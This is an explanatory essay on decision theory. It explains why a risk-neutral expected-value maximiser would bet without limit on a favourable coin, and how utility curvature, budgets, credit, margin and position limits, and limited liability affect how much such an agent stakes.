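# Why a risk-neutral maximiser of expected value bets without limit, and what stops it

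## Bets, expected value and attitudes to risk

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or fund, should choose when it is unsure what will result. Bets are the field's standard test case because they can be described by just their possible gains and losses and the probability of each.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone offers even money on heads. A $1 stake then wins $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 with probability 0.4, so the bet favours whoever takes it. How much the bettor should stake depends on what they want from money.

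People have played this game with real money. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave $25 each to 61 people, most of them students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The players had half an hour to bet any amounts they liked on a simulated 60/40 coin, and kept their final balance, up to $250. The instructions gave the odds in bold type.

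### Payoffs and their average

The *payoff* of a bet is the agent's net gain or loss from it. The *exposure*, or stake, is the number of units of the bet that the agent holds, written *x*; for the coin, it is the number of dollars on heads. A stake of *x* dollars has two possible payoffs, a gain of *x* and a loss of *x*. To get the *expected value*, multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results:

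0.6 × *x* + 0.4 × (−*x*) = 0.2*x*

The *edge*, written *μ*, is the expected payoff per unit of exposure. The coin has an edge of $0.20 per dollar staked. In the experiment, a player who opened with $5 on heads had an expected profit of $1, which Haghani and Dewey express as a 4% return on the $25 account.

The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because 20 cents on the dollar is an average that no single flip pays. Someone who bets $1 on each of 1,000 flips should win about 600 times and lose about 400, finishing roughly $200 ahead.

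For a long time mathematicians also took a gamble's worth to be its expected value. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli attacked that view in a Latin paper of 1738, now usually read in English translation as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgements are right, the ticket is worth different amounts to different people, so its worth cannot depend on its expected value alone.

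### Utility

Bernoulli's remedy was to keep the averaging and change the thing averaged. A *utility function*, written *u*, assigns a number to each outcome according to how good that outcome is for the agent. When the outcomes are levels of wealth, *u*(*w*) is the utility of ending up with wealth *w*. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. For an agent with wealth *w* who stakes *x* on the coin, it is:

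0.6 × *u*(*w* + *x*) + 0.4 × *u*(*w* − *x*)

Bernoulli also proposed a specific utility function, the logarithm. He argued that a small gain usually adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, so a ducat adds twice as much utility for someone with half the fortune. Summing these small gains produces a logarithmic curve. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom and so values that sum more than a poorer man would.

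Why should anyone average utilities, though, and not combine them in some other way? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
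- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.

According to the theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

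The axioms do not require utility to be linear in money. The shape of the utility curve depends on the agent's preferences, and lotteries can reveal it. Suppose the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $100 is 1. The utility of $50 is then the probability of winning $100, with nothing otherwise, that the agent considers exactly as good as a certain $50. If that probability is 0.5, the three points lie on a straight line, but if it is 0.7, the first $50 adds 0.7 to the agent's utility and the second adds only 0.3.

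Anyone who maximises expected utility is, by definition, indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome with the same expected *utility*. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the formula assumes neutrality towards risk in utility only. The same agent may be neutral towards risk in money, averse to it or even keen on it. The theory therefore does not require everyone to ignore risk, though this is often misunderstood.

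### Straight and curved utility

An agent is *risk neutral* if it ranks gambles by expected money alone. Equivalently, its utility is linear in money, so each extra dollar adds the same utility whether the agent is poor or rich. A risk-neutral holder of Bernoulli's ticket values it at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000 ducats. He refuses to sell it for 9,999 ducats but accepts 10,001, even if the ticket is all he owns. He also finds a $2 stake on the coin exactly twice as good as a $1 stake, and a $2,000 stake two thousand times as good, so his preferences alone don't determine a best stake.

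An agent is *risk averse* if it prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same expected value. Its utility function is then *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* proves the link by drawing a straight line between two points on the utility curve. The expected utility of a gamble between those two outcomes lies on the line. The utility of receiving the gamble's expected value for certain is higher, because it lies on the curve, and a concave curve runs above the line.

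In Bernoulli's example, two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair game, so each will finish with either 150 or 50. Each player's expected wealth is still 100 ducats, but with logarithmic utility the gamble is only as good as having √(50 × 150) ducats for certain, or a little under 87. Playing is therefore equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who started with 200 ducats, the same stake would be equivalent to losing only a little over 6. Bernoulli concluded that a gambler is more imprudent the larger the share of his fortune he stakes.

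He also noticed that the old rule of expected value remains a good approximation for small stakes, because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a range that is tiny compared with the agent's wealth. A risk-averse millionaire and a risk-neutral one will treat a $1 bet on the coin in almost the same way.

Some philosophers object to explaining risk aversion by the shape of the utility curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum for the chance of more. Under expected utility theory, both must have concave utility functions, although the second drinker would say that she values each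 cup equally and objects to the gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak has built a rival theory for people like her, with a separate function for the weight an agent gives to worse outcomes. The objection is a strong one about why people avoid risk, but it does not change the mathematical result that an agent who maximises expected utility is risk averse in money exactly when its utility is concave.

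### The price of risk

The sure 87 ducats in Bernoulli's game are a *certainty equivalent*, which is the sure sum that an agent finds as good as a given gamble. The *risk premium* is the expected value of the gamble minus its certainty equivalent. It is the most expected value the agent would give up to avoid the risk. For a risk-neutral agent, the certainty equivalent equals the expected value, so the premium is zero.

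Suppose a player's total wealth is $25 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, a concave function. She considers betting $24 that the coin will land heads.

1. If she wins she will have $49, with utility 7. If she loses she will have $1, with utility 1.
2. Her expected utility is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6.
3. The sure sum with utility 4.6 is 4.6² = $21.16. This is her certainty equivalent.
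4. Her expected wealth is 0.6 × $49 + 0.4 × $1 = $29.80, so the risk premium is $29.80 − $21.16 = $8.64.

She already has $25, and the bet is worth only $21.16 to her, so she should refuse it. A risk-neutral player with the same $25 would accept because the expected gain is $4.80.

The square-root player will still bet on this coin if the stake is small enough. If she stakes $7, she will finish with $32 or $18. Her expected wealth is $26.40 and her certainty equivalent is $25.92, so the risk premium falls to 48 cents. She gains by betting because the certainty equivalent is more than the $25 she started with. At a $1 stake the premium is about one cent. Her preferences and the coin's odds are the same in all three cases, which differ only in the size of the stake.

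Risk premiums also explain why insurance can suit both the buyer and the seller. Bernoulli describes a Petersburg merchant, Caius, who is waiting for goods worth 10,000 rubles to come by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred usually sink on that route at that time of year, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest cover costs 800, which he thinks is outrageous. With logarithmic utility, he should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, because his risk premium is then more than the extra 300. The insurer needs a fortune of at least 14,243 rubles for it to make sense to take on the risk at that price.

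### Average, median and worst outcome

Expected utility uses every outcome of a gamble together with its probability. People who compare bets often want a single figure in money instead, such as the expected value, the median outcome or the worst outcome. The agent has at least an even chance of doing as well as the *median* outcome or better, and at least an even chance of doing that well or worse. The *worst* outcome is the lowest that can occur, however unlikely. The three figures can differ greatly, as some bets on the coin show.

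| Bet on heads, starting from $25 | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Worst final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip, staking $5 | $26 | $30 | $20 |
| One flip, staking all $25 | $30 | $50 | $0 |
| 300 flips, staking a fifth of current wealth each time | $3,220,637 | $10,504 | Far below one cent |

On a single flip, the median is the result of winning, because heads is more likely, and it is higher than the mean. Over 300 flips, the mean is higher. Haghani and Dewey calculated the mean and median in the last row for a version of their game with no cap, and they attribute the gap to a small number of enormous payouts. A player who got 210 heads would collect about $2 billion, and results like that pull the mean far above what a typical player wins. The typical player gets about 180 heads and 120 tails. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so a win and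 a loss together leave her 4% down, and her 60 extra wins have to make up for those losses.

A risk-neutral agent ranks options only by their expected value. At the other extreme, the *maximin* rule ranks them by their worst outcomes. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that the philosopher John Rawls based his theory of justice on this rule, arguing that people who did not know their place in society would focus on the worst that could happen to them. Maximin forbids any bet on the coin, however small, because it might lose. It would permit an arbitrage, a position that costs nothing and can never lose, but no bet on the coin is an arbitrage.

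Few people follow either rule exactly, and the players in the experiment did not converge on any other. At some point, 18 of the 61 staked everything on one flip. Others made small, constant bets throughout, and quite a few thought it wise to raise their stakes after a loss. By the end, 28% had gone bust, while 21% had reached the cap or come close to it. Afterwards, three-quarters of those who answered a question about the coin believed that it favoured heads. They knew that the bet was a good one, but they still had to decide how much of their $25 to stake, as any agent offered a favourable bet must.

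## Why a linear objective has no best stake

A risk-neutral player with $25 will bet all of it on one flip of the 60/40 coin. If a friend lends her another $25 interest-free, she will bet that too, along with anything more the friend will lend her.

### The derivation

Suppose an agent has wealth *w* and holds exposure *x* in a bet with edge *μ*. Her expected wealth is:

*w* + *μx*

Her expected wealth, plotted against *x*, is a straight line with slope *μ*. Each extra dollar she stakes adds *μ* to it, whether *x* is 3 or 3 million. If *μ* is positive, every stake is worse than the one a dollar above it, so no stake is best. An infinite stake is not an option, because every stake she can choose is a finite number of dollars.

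With free and unlimited credit, the coin offers choices like these:

| Stake on heads | Expected gain | Loss if the coin lands tails | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.20 | $1 | 40% |
| $100 | $20 | $100 | 40% |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 40% |

A player who has $25 and stakes $1 million has a 40% chance of ending up $999,975 in debt. Her calculation already includes that debt. Because her utility is linear, losing the millionth dollar reduces it by as much as losing the first, so she has the same reason to stake the millionth dollar as the first.

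She wants to bet without limit whenever the edge is positive, however small it is. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.5001 gives her an edge of only a fiftieth of a cent per dollar, but that is enough. If the edge is zero, every stake is equally good. If it is negative, her best stake is zero, unless she can take the other side at the same odds, in which case she wants to bet without limit on that side.

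This can also happen when utility isn't linear. Giller (2025), in *Risk Limited Asset Allocation with a Budget Threshold Utility Function*, considers a trader who counts every dollar below a profit target but places no value on profit above it, which makes the utility function concave with a kink at the target. But Giller sets the target equal to the position's own expected profit, so doubling the position also doubles the target, and expected utility is again proportional to the size of the position. On the 60/40 coin, the target is 20 cents per dollar staked. A win counts as only $0.20 and a loss as −$1, so each dollar staked is worth 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, and the trader refuses the bet at any size. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the target would be 80 cents and each dollar staked would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, so the trader would want to bet without limit.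 In both cases, no finite stake above zero is best, because doubling the stake doubles its value to the trader.

### Several assets

With *n* bets or assets, expected wealth is:

*w* + *μ*₁*x*₁ + *μ*₂*x*₂ + … + *μₙxₙ*

If even one bet has a positive edge, there is no best stake, because the agent can keep increasing her expected value by staking more on that bet and leaving her other holdings unchanged. This is true even if every other bet is bad, since she can ignore them.

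Sometimes the agent can keep raising her expected wealth only by combining assets. Suppose asset A has an expected return of 5% and asset B an expected return of 3%. The agent borrows a dollar's worth of B, sells it, and buys A with the proceeds. This costs her nothing today and earns 2 cents on average, and she can repeat it as long as someone will lend her B. The combination is a *direction*, meaning a set of holdings in fixed proportions that she can scale up.

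Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, study an investor whose portfolio must cost exactly her initial wealth. This restricts only the net cost, so she can add any multiple of a zero-cost position, such as a bond bought with borrowed money. If that position has a positive expected gain, her expected final wealth grows without bound as she adds more of it. If she can borrow and sell every asset freely, she can find such a position unless all the assets have the same expected return, in which case she has no reason to prefer one portfolio to another.

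Correlations appear nowhere in the formula. A risk-neutral agent pays nothing extra for an asset that does well when her other holdings do badly.

### Linear programmes and factories

*Linear programming* is the study of how to maximise a linear total subject to linear constraints. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on two coins, with edges of 0.2 and 0.1, but won't let the stake on the first exceed the stake on the second by more than $10. If the stakes are *a* and *b*, the bettor's problem is to maximise 0.2*a* + 0.1*b*, with *a* − *b* ≤ 10 and neither stake negative.

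The bookmaker's rule would limit her stake if she bet only on the first coin, but she can stake 10 + *t* dollars on the first coin and *t* on the second, for any *t* ≥ 0. The difference is always $10, and her expected gain is 2 + 0.3*t*. These pairs of stakes form a *ray*, a half-line that stays within the permitted region. If the objective rises along a ray, the programme is *unbounded*. A linear programme with at least one permitted point has either such a ray or an optimum. If the bookmaker also caps the second stake at $50, *t* cannot exceed 50, and the best choice is $60 on the first coin and $50 on the second, for an expected gain of $17.

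Economists meet the same problem in the theory of the firm. A factory has *constant returns to scale* if doubling all its inputs doubles its output, which keeps the cost of each unit the same at any scale. Suppose each unit costs $8 to make and the firm can sell as many as it likes at $10. Profit is then $2 times output, so the firm can always earn more by making more, and no level of output is best. At a price of $8 every level of output is equally good, and below $8 the firm should make nothing. Economists usually conclude that a price of $10 can't last in a competitive market, because firms would expand until the price fell to $8.

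The factory's profit is certain, so unlimited demand doesn't come from a taste for gambling. A risk-averse owner would want to expand the factory just as much, but she would not bet without limit on the coin.

### The St. Petersburg game

An older puzzle, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter in 1713, involves a single gamble with infinite expected value. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The first prize contributes ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second contributes ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later prize also contributes $1, so the sum has no limit. Yet Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli thought any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for 20 ducats.

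A single St. Petersburg ticket has infinite expected value, whereas every stake on the 60/40 coin has a finite one, and the coin has no best stake because the player can always stake more. If she has $25 and no credit, the coin does have a best stake, but the ticket is still worth infinitely much to her by the rule of expected value. But if the casino has only about $1.07 billion and the game ends when it can't cover the next prize, only the first thirty prizes count, and the ticket's expected value falls to $30.

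Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that the ticket has no certainty equivalent for a risk-neutral buyer, whom they call Lin, because no sure thing is exactly as good as the ticket. A version of the ticket that pays nothing if heads has not come up after *n* flips is worth exactly *n* dollars. The full ticket is never worse than this version and is sometimes better, so it is worth more than *n* dollars, whatever *n* is. But the full ticket is also sure to pay some finite sum, so anything Lin values above every finite sum (they suggest true love) is better than the ticket. By contrast, a $100 stake on the 60/40 coin has a certainty equivalent, a gain of $20.

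Lin's preferences can also cost her money. She owns one ticket, and a stranger offers to swap it for another, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip to the stranger's house costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has already been played and paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home without swapping, $50 poorer. She would have done the same for any finite prize. Russell and Isaacs count this against her, because staying at home was a better plan and no other plan was sure to do better. They are more lenient about cases where every available plan is worse than some other. The coin bettor deserves similar leniency, because whichever stake she picks, a better one was available.

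Daniel Bernoulli's answer to the game was the logarithm. For someone with no other money, the expected utility of the ticket is:

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

So the ticket is worth as much as a certain $4. A buyer with more money should pay more, up to $10.95 if she has $1,000 and $20.88 if she has $1 million. The expected logarithm is finite because each doubling of the prize adds only a fixed amount to its logarithm, while the probability halves.

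Bernoulli's logarithm solves the original game, but the mathematician Karl Menger later pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize for a first head on toss *n* is *e* to the power 2ⁿ dollars, the first four prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. The logarithm of each prize is 2ⁿ and its probability is 1/2ⁿ, so every term in the sum is 1 again. Large enough prizes cause the same problem for any utility function without an upper bound.

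### Choosing when nothing is best

Suppose the credit really is free and unlimited. What should a risk-neutral bettor do?

The rule "take the best option" doesn't help the coin bettor. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) defines a best option as one that is at least as good as every other on the menu, and cites a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. The theorem is that a finite menu has a best option if the agent can compare every pair of options and her strict preferences never run in a circle. So if a finite menu has no best option, her preferences must contain a gap or a cycle. The coin bettor can rank any two stakes and her preferences have no cycles, so she lacks a best stake only because her menu is infinite. Sen advises people with gaps in their rankings to choose an option that no other option strictly beats, but that doesn't help her either, because for every stake there is a slightly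 larger one that she strictly prefers.

The philosopher John Pollock gave an example in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. On any given evening it is better to wait. However, someone who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than opening it on any evening. A bettor who keeps adding one more dollar before letting anyone toss the coin has the same problem, since she never gets to bet. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a series of apparently reasonable choices that converges on a final choice far worse than one would expect from the series.

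Charities can face a version of the problem. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, considers a trust whose money earns compound interest while people go on needing help. Whenever the trustees spend it, they might have helped more people by waiting longer.

#### Settle for enough

The philosopher Michael Slote holds that a rational agent may *satisfice*, or choose an option that is good enough even when a better one is available. *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) illustrates this with someone looking for lunch in a cafeteria. A satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser continues down the line until she has seen everything or runs out of time.

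A bettor could decide that an expected gain of $1,000 is enough and stake $5,000. The standard objection, which *Optimization and Beyond* repeats, is that any such threshold is arbitrary. This objection is especially strong for the coin bet. In the cafeteria, looking further takes time, which is a good reason to stop, but the bettor can raise her stake from $5,000 to $6,000 just by writing a different number on the betting slip.

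Whether a choice can be good enough also depends on the shape of the utility function. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If a longer life is always better but its utility has a ceiling, you have no best choice, but you can get as close to the ceiling as you like by choosing a long enough life. If a life of *n* years has utility 1 − 1/*n*, for example, choosing a million years leaves you a millionth short of the ceiling. Linear utility has no ceiling, so the possible gain from staking more is unlimited whether a bettor has staked $1 or $1 million.

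Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in the linear case "What should I do?" has no single answer, and that we must settle for a ranking in which two years is better than one and three better than two. That seems right. They add that people will still pick something, just as a donkey between two equally good bales of hay will eat one rather than starve. The comparison is loose, because the bales are equally good, whereas some stakes are better than others.

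#### Fix a stopping point

Another proposal is to choose a limit in advance and stick to it. Arntzenius and colleagues test this on a story in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking piece 1 gets her more apple and makes no difference to whether she can stay. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

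If Eve can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she is safe, although a plan to take a million and one would have been better. A resolution she can revise is useless, because after the millionth piece she has the same reason to take the next. Arntzenius and colleagues accept the uncomfortable consequence that if Eve can't bind herself, and is certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame the disaster on her inability to bind herself, not on her reasoning. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* and argues that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

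The coin bettor is better off than Eve because she can't add another dollar once the coin is in the air. She can easily make sure that she stops, but the stopping rule gives her no reason to choose one stake over another.

#### Look for improvements

Pollock came to think that rational choice can't require an optimum. In *Against Optimality*, he describes an office robot that must deliver a document to either of two offices, where office 1 is slightly easier to reach. The plan "go to office 2, then recharge the battery" is better than "go to office 1", because recharging has value too. But "go to office 1, then recharge" is better still. Since an agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful errand, hardly any plan is optimal, and it would be absurd to conclude that the robot should not adopt any plan.

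Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, proposes that an agent should judge a new plan by whether it improves the whole collection of plans she has already adopted. If she has none, she compares it with doing nothing. He describes the resulting decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target.

This is sensible advice for an agent who thinks of her options one at a time and has to act before she has thought of them all. It permits the coin bettor to stake $1, since that is better than nothing, and then to raise the stake to $100 and to $1 million. But she could see from the start that every increase would be an improvement, so the advice gives her a reason to bet but no particular amount to stake.

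### The missing constraint

A decision theorist could dismiss the question as badly posed by banning infinite menus or insisting that rational agents have bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues call this a "craven line of retreat" and would take it only as a last resort, because such restrictions seem ad hoc.

When a linear programme turns out to be unbounded, people who build models for practical use naturally look for a constraint that someone forgot to write down. Giller, writing about trading, calls the lack of a natural limit on positions an "obvious defect" and repairs it by adding a maximum position *L*. He argues that this loses nothing in practice, because all real investors face such a limit, either from their finite wealth and credit or from their firm's risk managers.

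The charity puzzle can be treated the same way. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the money will eventually be enough to solve all the world's problems, and that further growth will then have no value. This fails if the cost of solving them grows faster than the investment, though the end of the universe will still set a deadline. The post says that this last point may not be a very satisfactory response.

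For real bets, the modeller's reading is almost always correct, because nobody has unlimited free credit or can cover unlimited losses. But it doesn't answer Pollock's question about the wine, because he stipulated that the wine improves forever. A principle of rational choice is also incomplete if it works only when the options happen to be limited.

Adding the constraint also has a drawback, because a small change in the expected return can cause a large change in position. With Giller's limit in place, his trader holds +*L* when the expected return is high enough, −*L* when it is low enough, and nothing in between. A purely risk-neutral trader doesn't have even that middle range. The limit sets the size of her position and her estimate of the edge affects only which side she takes, so if that estimate changes from slightly above zero to slightly below it, she goes from the largest position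 she can hold on one side to the largest on the other.

Baggiani and colleagues are therefore somewhat wary of outside trading limits. They note that such limits often restore an optimum but change the nature of the problem, because the limit then keeps the position finite when the investor's own attitude to gains and losses might have done so. They ask which preferences rule out unlimited positions on their own, in every market without arbitrage. Logarithmic utility does, but linear utility does not, so a risk-neutral investor's position can be finite only because of something other than her preferences.

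## Budgets, credit and capacity limits

Even a risk-neutral bettor has to stop when she reaches the limit on what she can stake. Suppose her stake *x* on the 60/40 coin can't exceed some amount *B*. Her expected gain, 0.2*x*, rises in a straight line up to that limit, so her best stake is *B*. With $25 and no credit, she stakes all $25 and expects to gain $5.

Economists call this a *corner solution* because the best choice lies on the boundary of what is possible. If the edge doubled to 0.4 she would still stake $25, but if her budget doubled she would stake $50.

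### The value of another dollar

If the limit rises from $25 to $26, her expected gain rises from $5.00 to $5.20. The *shadow value* of a limit is the improvement in the best available result when the limit rises by one unit. Here it is $0.20, which equals the edge and is the most interest she would pay to borrow a dollar for one flip, if she must repay the loan whatever happens. She borrows all she can at 15 cents on the dollar and nothing at 25 cents. The shadow value is zero for a cautious player who wants to stake only $7 of her $25.

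Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, use the same idea in a model of risk-neutral speculators with limited capital. They count the dollar itself as part of its value, so a dollar the coin bettor holds just before the flip is worth $1.20. Their speculators trade on several dates, and a dollar can be worth more on some dates than on others, which can make even a risk-neutral agent hold back.

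Suppose the bettor will get one more bet tomorrow, but only if today's coin lands tails. Tomorrow's coin pays even money and lands heads 90% of the time, so a dollar she still has after a loss is worth $1.80, while a dollar after a win is worth only $1. Staking a dollar today is worth 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1.80 = −$0.12, so she turns down the 60/40 coin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's speculators likewise keep a safety buffer because capital is most valuable when they are all short of it. If tomorrow's bet is the same whether she wins or loses today, she has no reason to hold money back, so she stakes everything each time, even though this will almost certainly ruin her if she keeps playing.

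### Several bets and one budget

A risk-neutral trader with a limited budget and several bets available chooses the one with the highest expected profit per dollar. Suppose contract A costs 50 cents and pays $1 with probability 0.60, while contract B costs 80 cents and pays $1 with probability 0.92. B has the higher expected profit per contract, 12 cents against 10. But $100 buys 200 of A, with an expected profit of $20, or 125 of B, with an expected profit of $15, so the trader puts the whole $100 into A.

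If B's chance of paying rises, she leaves her money in the other contract until that chance reaches 0.96, where both contracts have an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar. Just above 0.96 she moves everything into B, and she never splits her money to reduce risk.

A risk-neutral bettor splits her money when she can't stake all of it on the best bet. Suppose she has $25 and three even-money coins, which land heads 60%, 55% and 51% of the time. The bookmaker accepts at most $10 on each of the 60% and 55% coins, and any amount on the 51% coin. She stakes $10, $10 and $5, for an expected gain of $2 + $1 + $0.10 = $3.10. An extra dollar of cash would go on the 51% coin, so it is worth 2 cents. Raising the limit on the 60% coin by a dollar is worth 18 cents, because she would move a dollar there from the 51% coin, gaining 20 cents and losing 2.

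Brunnermeier and Pedersen's speculators likewise hold only the assets with the highest expected profit per dollar of capital tied up, so in equilibrium all the assets they hold must offer the same expected return on that capital. If one asset ties up twice as much capital per unit as another, its price must be twice as far from its true value to attract them.

### Where the limit comes from

An agent's own cash is the most obvious limit, and credit extends it. Lenders usually accept a security as collateral for a loan to buy it, but they won't lend its full price. The buyer has to supply the difference, called the *margin*, from her own capital. With a 10% margin, $1,000 of capital can support a $10,000 position. Selling a borrowed asset also requires margin, so a trade that appears to need no money, such as selling a borrowed asset to pay for a different one, still ties up capital for both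 the sale and the purchase.

Lenders can change the margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that in October 1987, when the stock market crashed, the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader with $900,000 could have held 180 contracts before the change and only 60 after it, even if she had lost nothing.

Credit may even shrink as the bet improves. In the simplest version of a numerical example in their paper, speculators have $900 to trade an asset whose true value is $120 and whose last price was $130. Lenders don't know the true value, so they treat a large price movement as a sign of danger and demand more margin. They set the margin to cover losses in all but the worst 1% of outcomes. If the price falls to $115, the speculators expect to make $5 per unit and can afford about 27 units. If it falls to $100, they expect to make $20 per unit but can afford only about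 20 units.

*Position limits* cap the size of a trader's holding, however much money the trader has. A firm's risk managers may impose them on its traders, and an exchange may impose them on everyone who trades there. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections, limit each trader's investment to $500. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, explain that small educational markets of this kind are exempt from anti-gambling law.

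Finally, the agent can't hold more of a bet than other people offer. A bookmaker may refuse large stakes, or a seller may have only 100 contracts at the advertised price, after which the buyer must pay more to someone else. A cap on winnings also limits how much the agent should stake. In Haghani and Dewey's experiment, where no player could take home more than $250, a risk-neutral player with $200 and one flip left should have staked $50. A larger stake would have increased her possible loss but not her possible gain.

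When several limits apply at once, only the tightest one matters. Suppose a trader can bet on the 60/40 coin under these conditions:

| Limit | Largest stake it allows | Value of raising it by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own cash | $1,000 without borrowing | $0 |
| Own cash plus interest-free credit | $5,000 | $0 |
| Her firm's position limit | $3,000 | $0 |
| Amount the bookmaker will accept | $2,000 | $0.20 |

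The bettor stakes $2,000, the most the bookmaker will accept. More cash, more credit or a higher position limit at her firm would not change that. If the bookmaker raised his limit above $3,000, her firm's $3,000 position limit would cap her stake instead.

### Giller's all-or-nothing rule

Giller describes a trader who ignores any profit above a target equal to her position's own expected profit. She either holds the largest position allowed or takes no position. Giller calls the target a "budget", but it does not limit how much the trader can spend.

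For each unit she holds, ignoring the better-than-average results costs her half the average distance between the actual return and the expected return. Giller calls this a "risk cost". If returns follow a normal distribution, it is about 0.4 times their standard deviation, *s*. With an expected return of *α* per unit and an outside limit of *L* on the position, her best choice is:

- hold +*L* if *α* is above 0.4*s*;
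- hold −*L* if *α* is below −0.4*s*;
- otherwise hold nothing.

If an asset's returns have a standard deviation of 5%, she buys only if the expected return is above 2%. A rise in the expected return from 1.9% to 2.1% takes her from holding nothing to holding as much as she is allowed. If the standard deviation then rises to 6%, the threshold becomes 2.4% and she sells everything, whereas many investors would sell only a little.

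The number 0.4 changes little with the shape of the distribution. It falls only to about 0.35 across the range Giller considers, from the normal distribution to one with much fatter tails. He suggests that traders treat it as a constant and estimate it from past data.

Giller reports that one correspondent called this utility function "irrational". The correspondent objected that it doesn't deter large losses strongly enough, and that it assigns no value to profits above the target, although these could make the next period's target easier to reach. The objection about losses is serious, because the trader is still risk neutral below the target.

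### When someone else bears the losses

A budget normally limits a bettor's losses as well as her stake. But if she borrows and can walk away from the debt, part of the loss falls on the lender. Shareholders have this protection, called *limited liability*, because a company's creditors usually can't claim the shareholders' other wealth.

Suppose a risk-neutral player has $25 and borrows $75 without interest. She bets the whole $100 at even money that a coin will land heads, which it does only 40% of the time. This is a bad bet, with an edge of −0.2. If she loses, she can't repay the loan.

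| Result | Chance | Player | Lender | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 40% | +$100 | $0 | +$100 |
| Tails | 60% | −$25 | −$75 | −$100 |
| Average | | +$25 | −$45 | −$20 |

The bet loses $20 on average, but the player gains $25 because the lender loses $45. If she had to repay the loan whatever happened, she would refuse to play.

Her expected gain from any stake *x* above $25 is 0.4*x* − 15. Each extra borrowed dollar adds 40 cents to it, because she keeps the winnings and the lender covers the loss. With unlimited credit, she would bet without limit on a coin that loses money on average. A small loan would not tempt her, because her expected gain is positive only if her stake is above $37.50.

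She is more careful when more of her own money is at risk. If the total stake is still $100 but she supplies *w* dollars of it, her expected gain is 40 − 0.6*w*, so she bets only if *w* is below about $67. *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, by Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, finds a similar threshold for a risk-averse firm. When the firm's value is low enough, it will "bet for resurrection" by putting as much as it can into a risky project. The paper also shows that limited liability always makes the firm's best exposure larger than under full liability.

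A lender who understood the bet would not accept these terms. To break even on average on the $75, he would have to demand $187.50 after a win. The player, who started with $25, would then finish with $12.50 on heads and nothing on tails, or $5 on average. She would bear the whole average loss of $20, so she would refuse. Limited liability therefore leads to bad bets mainly when the lender misjudges the risk, can't see what the borrower does with the money, or expects someone else to compensate him.

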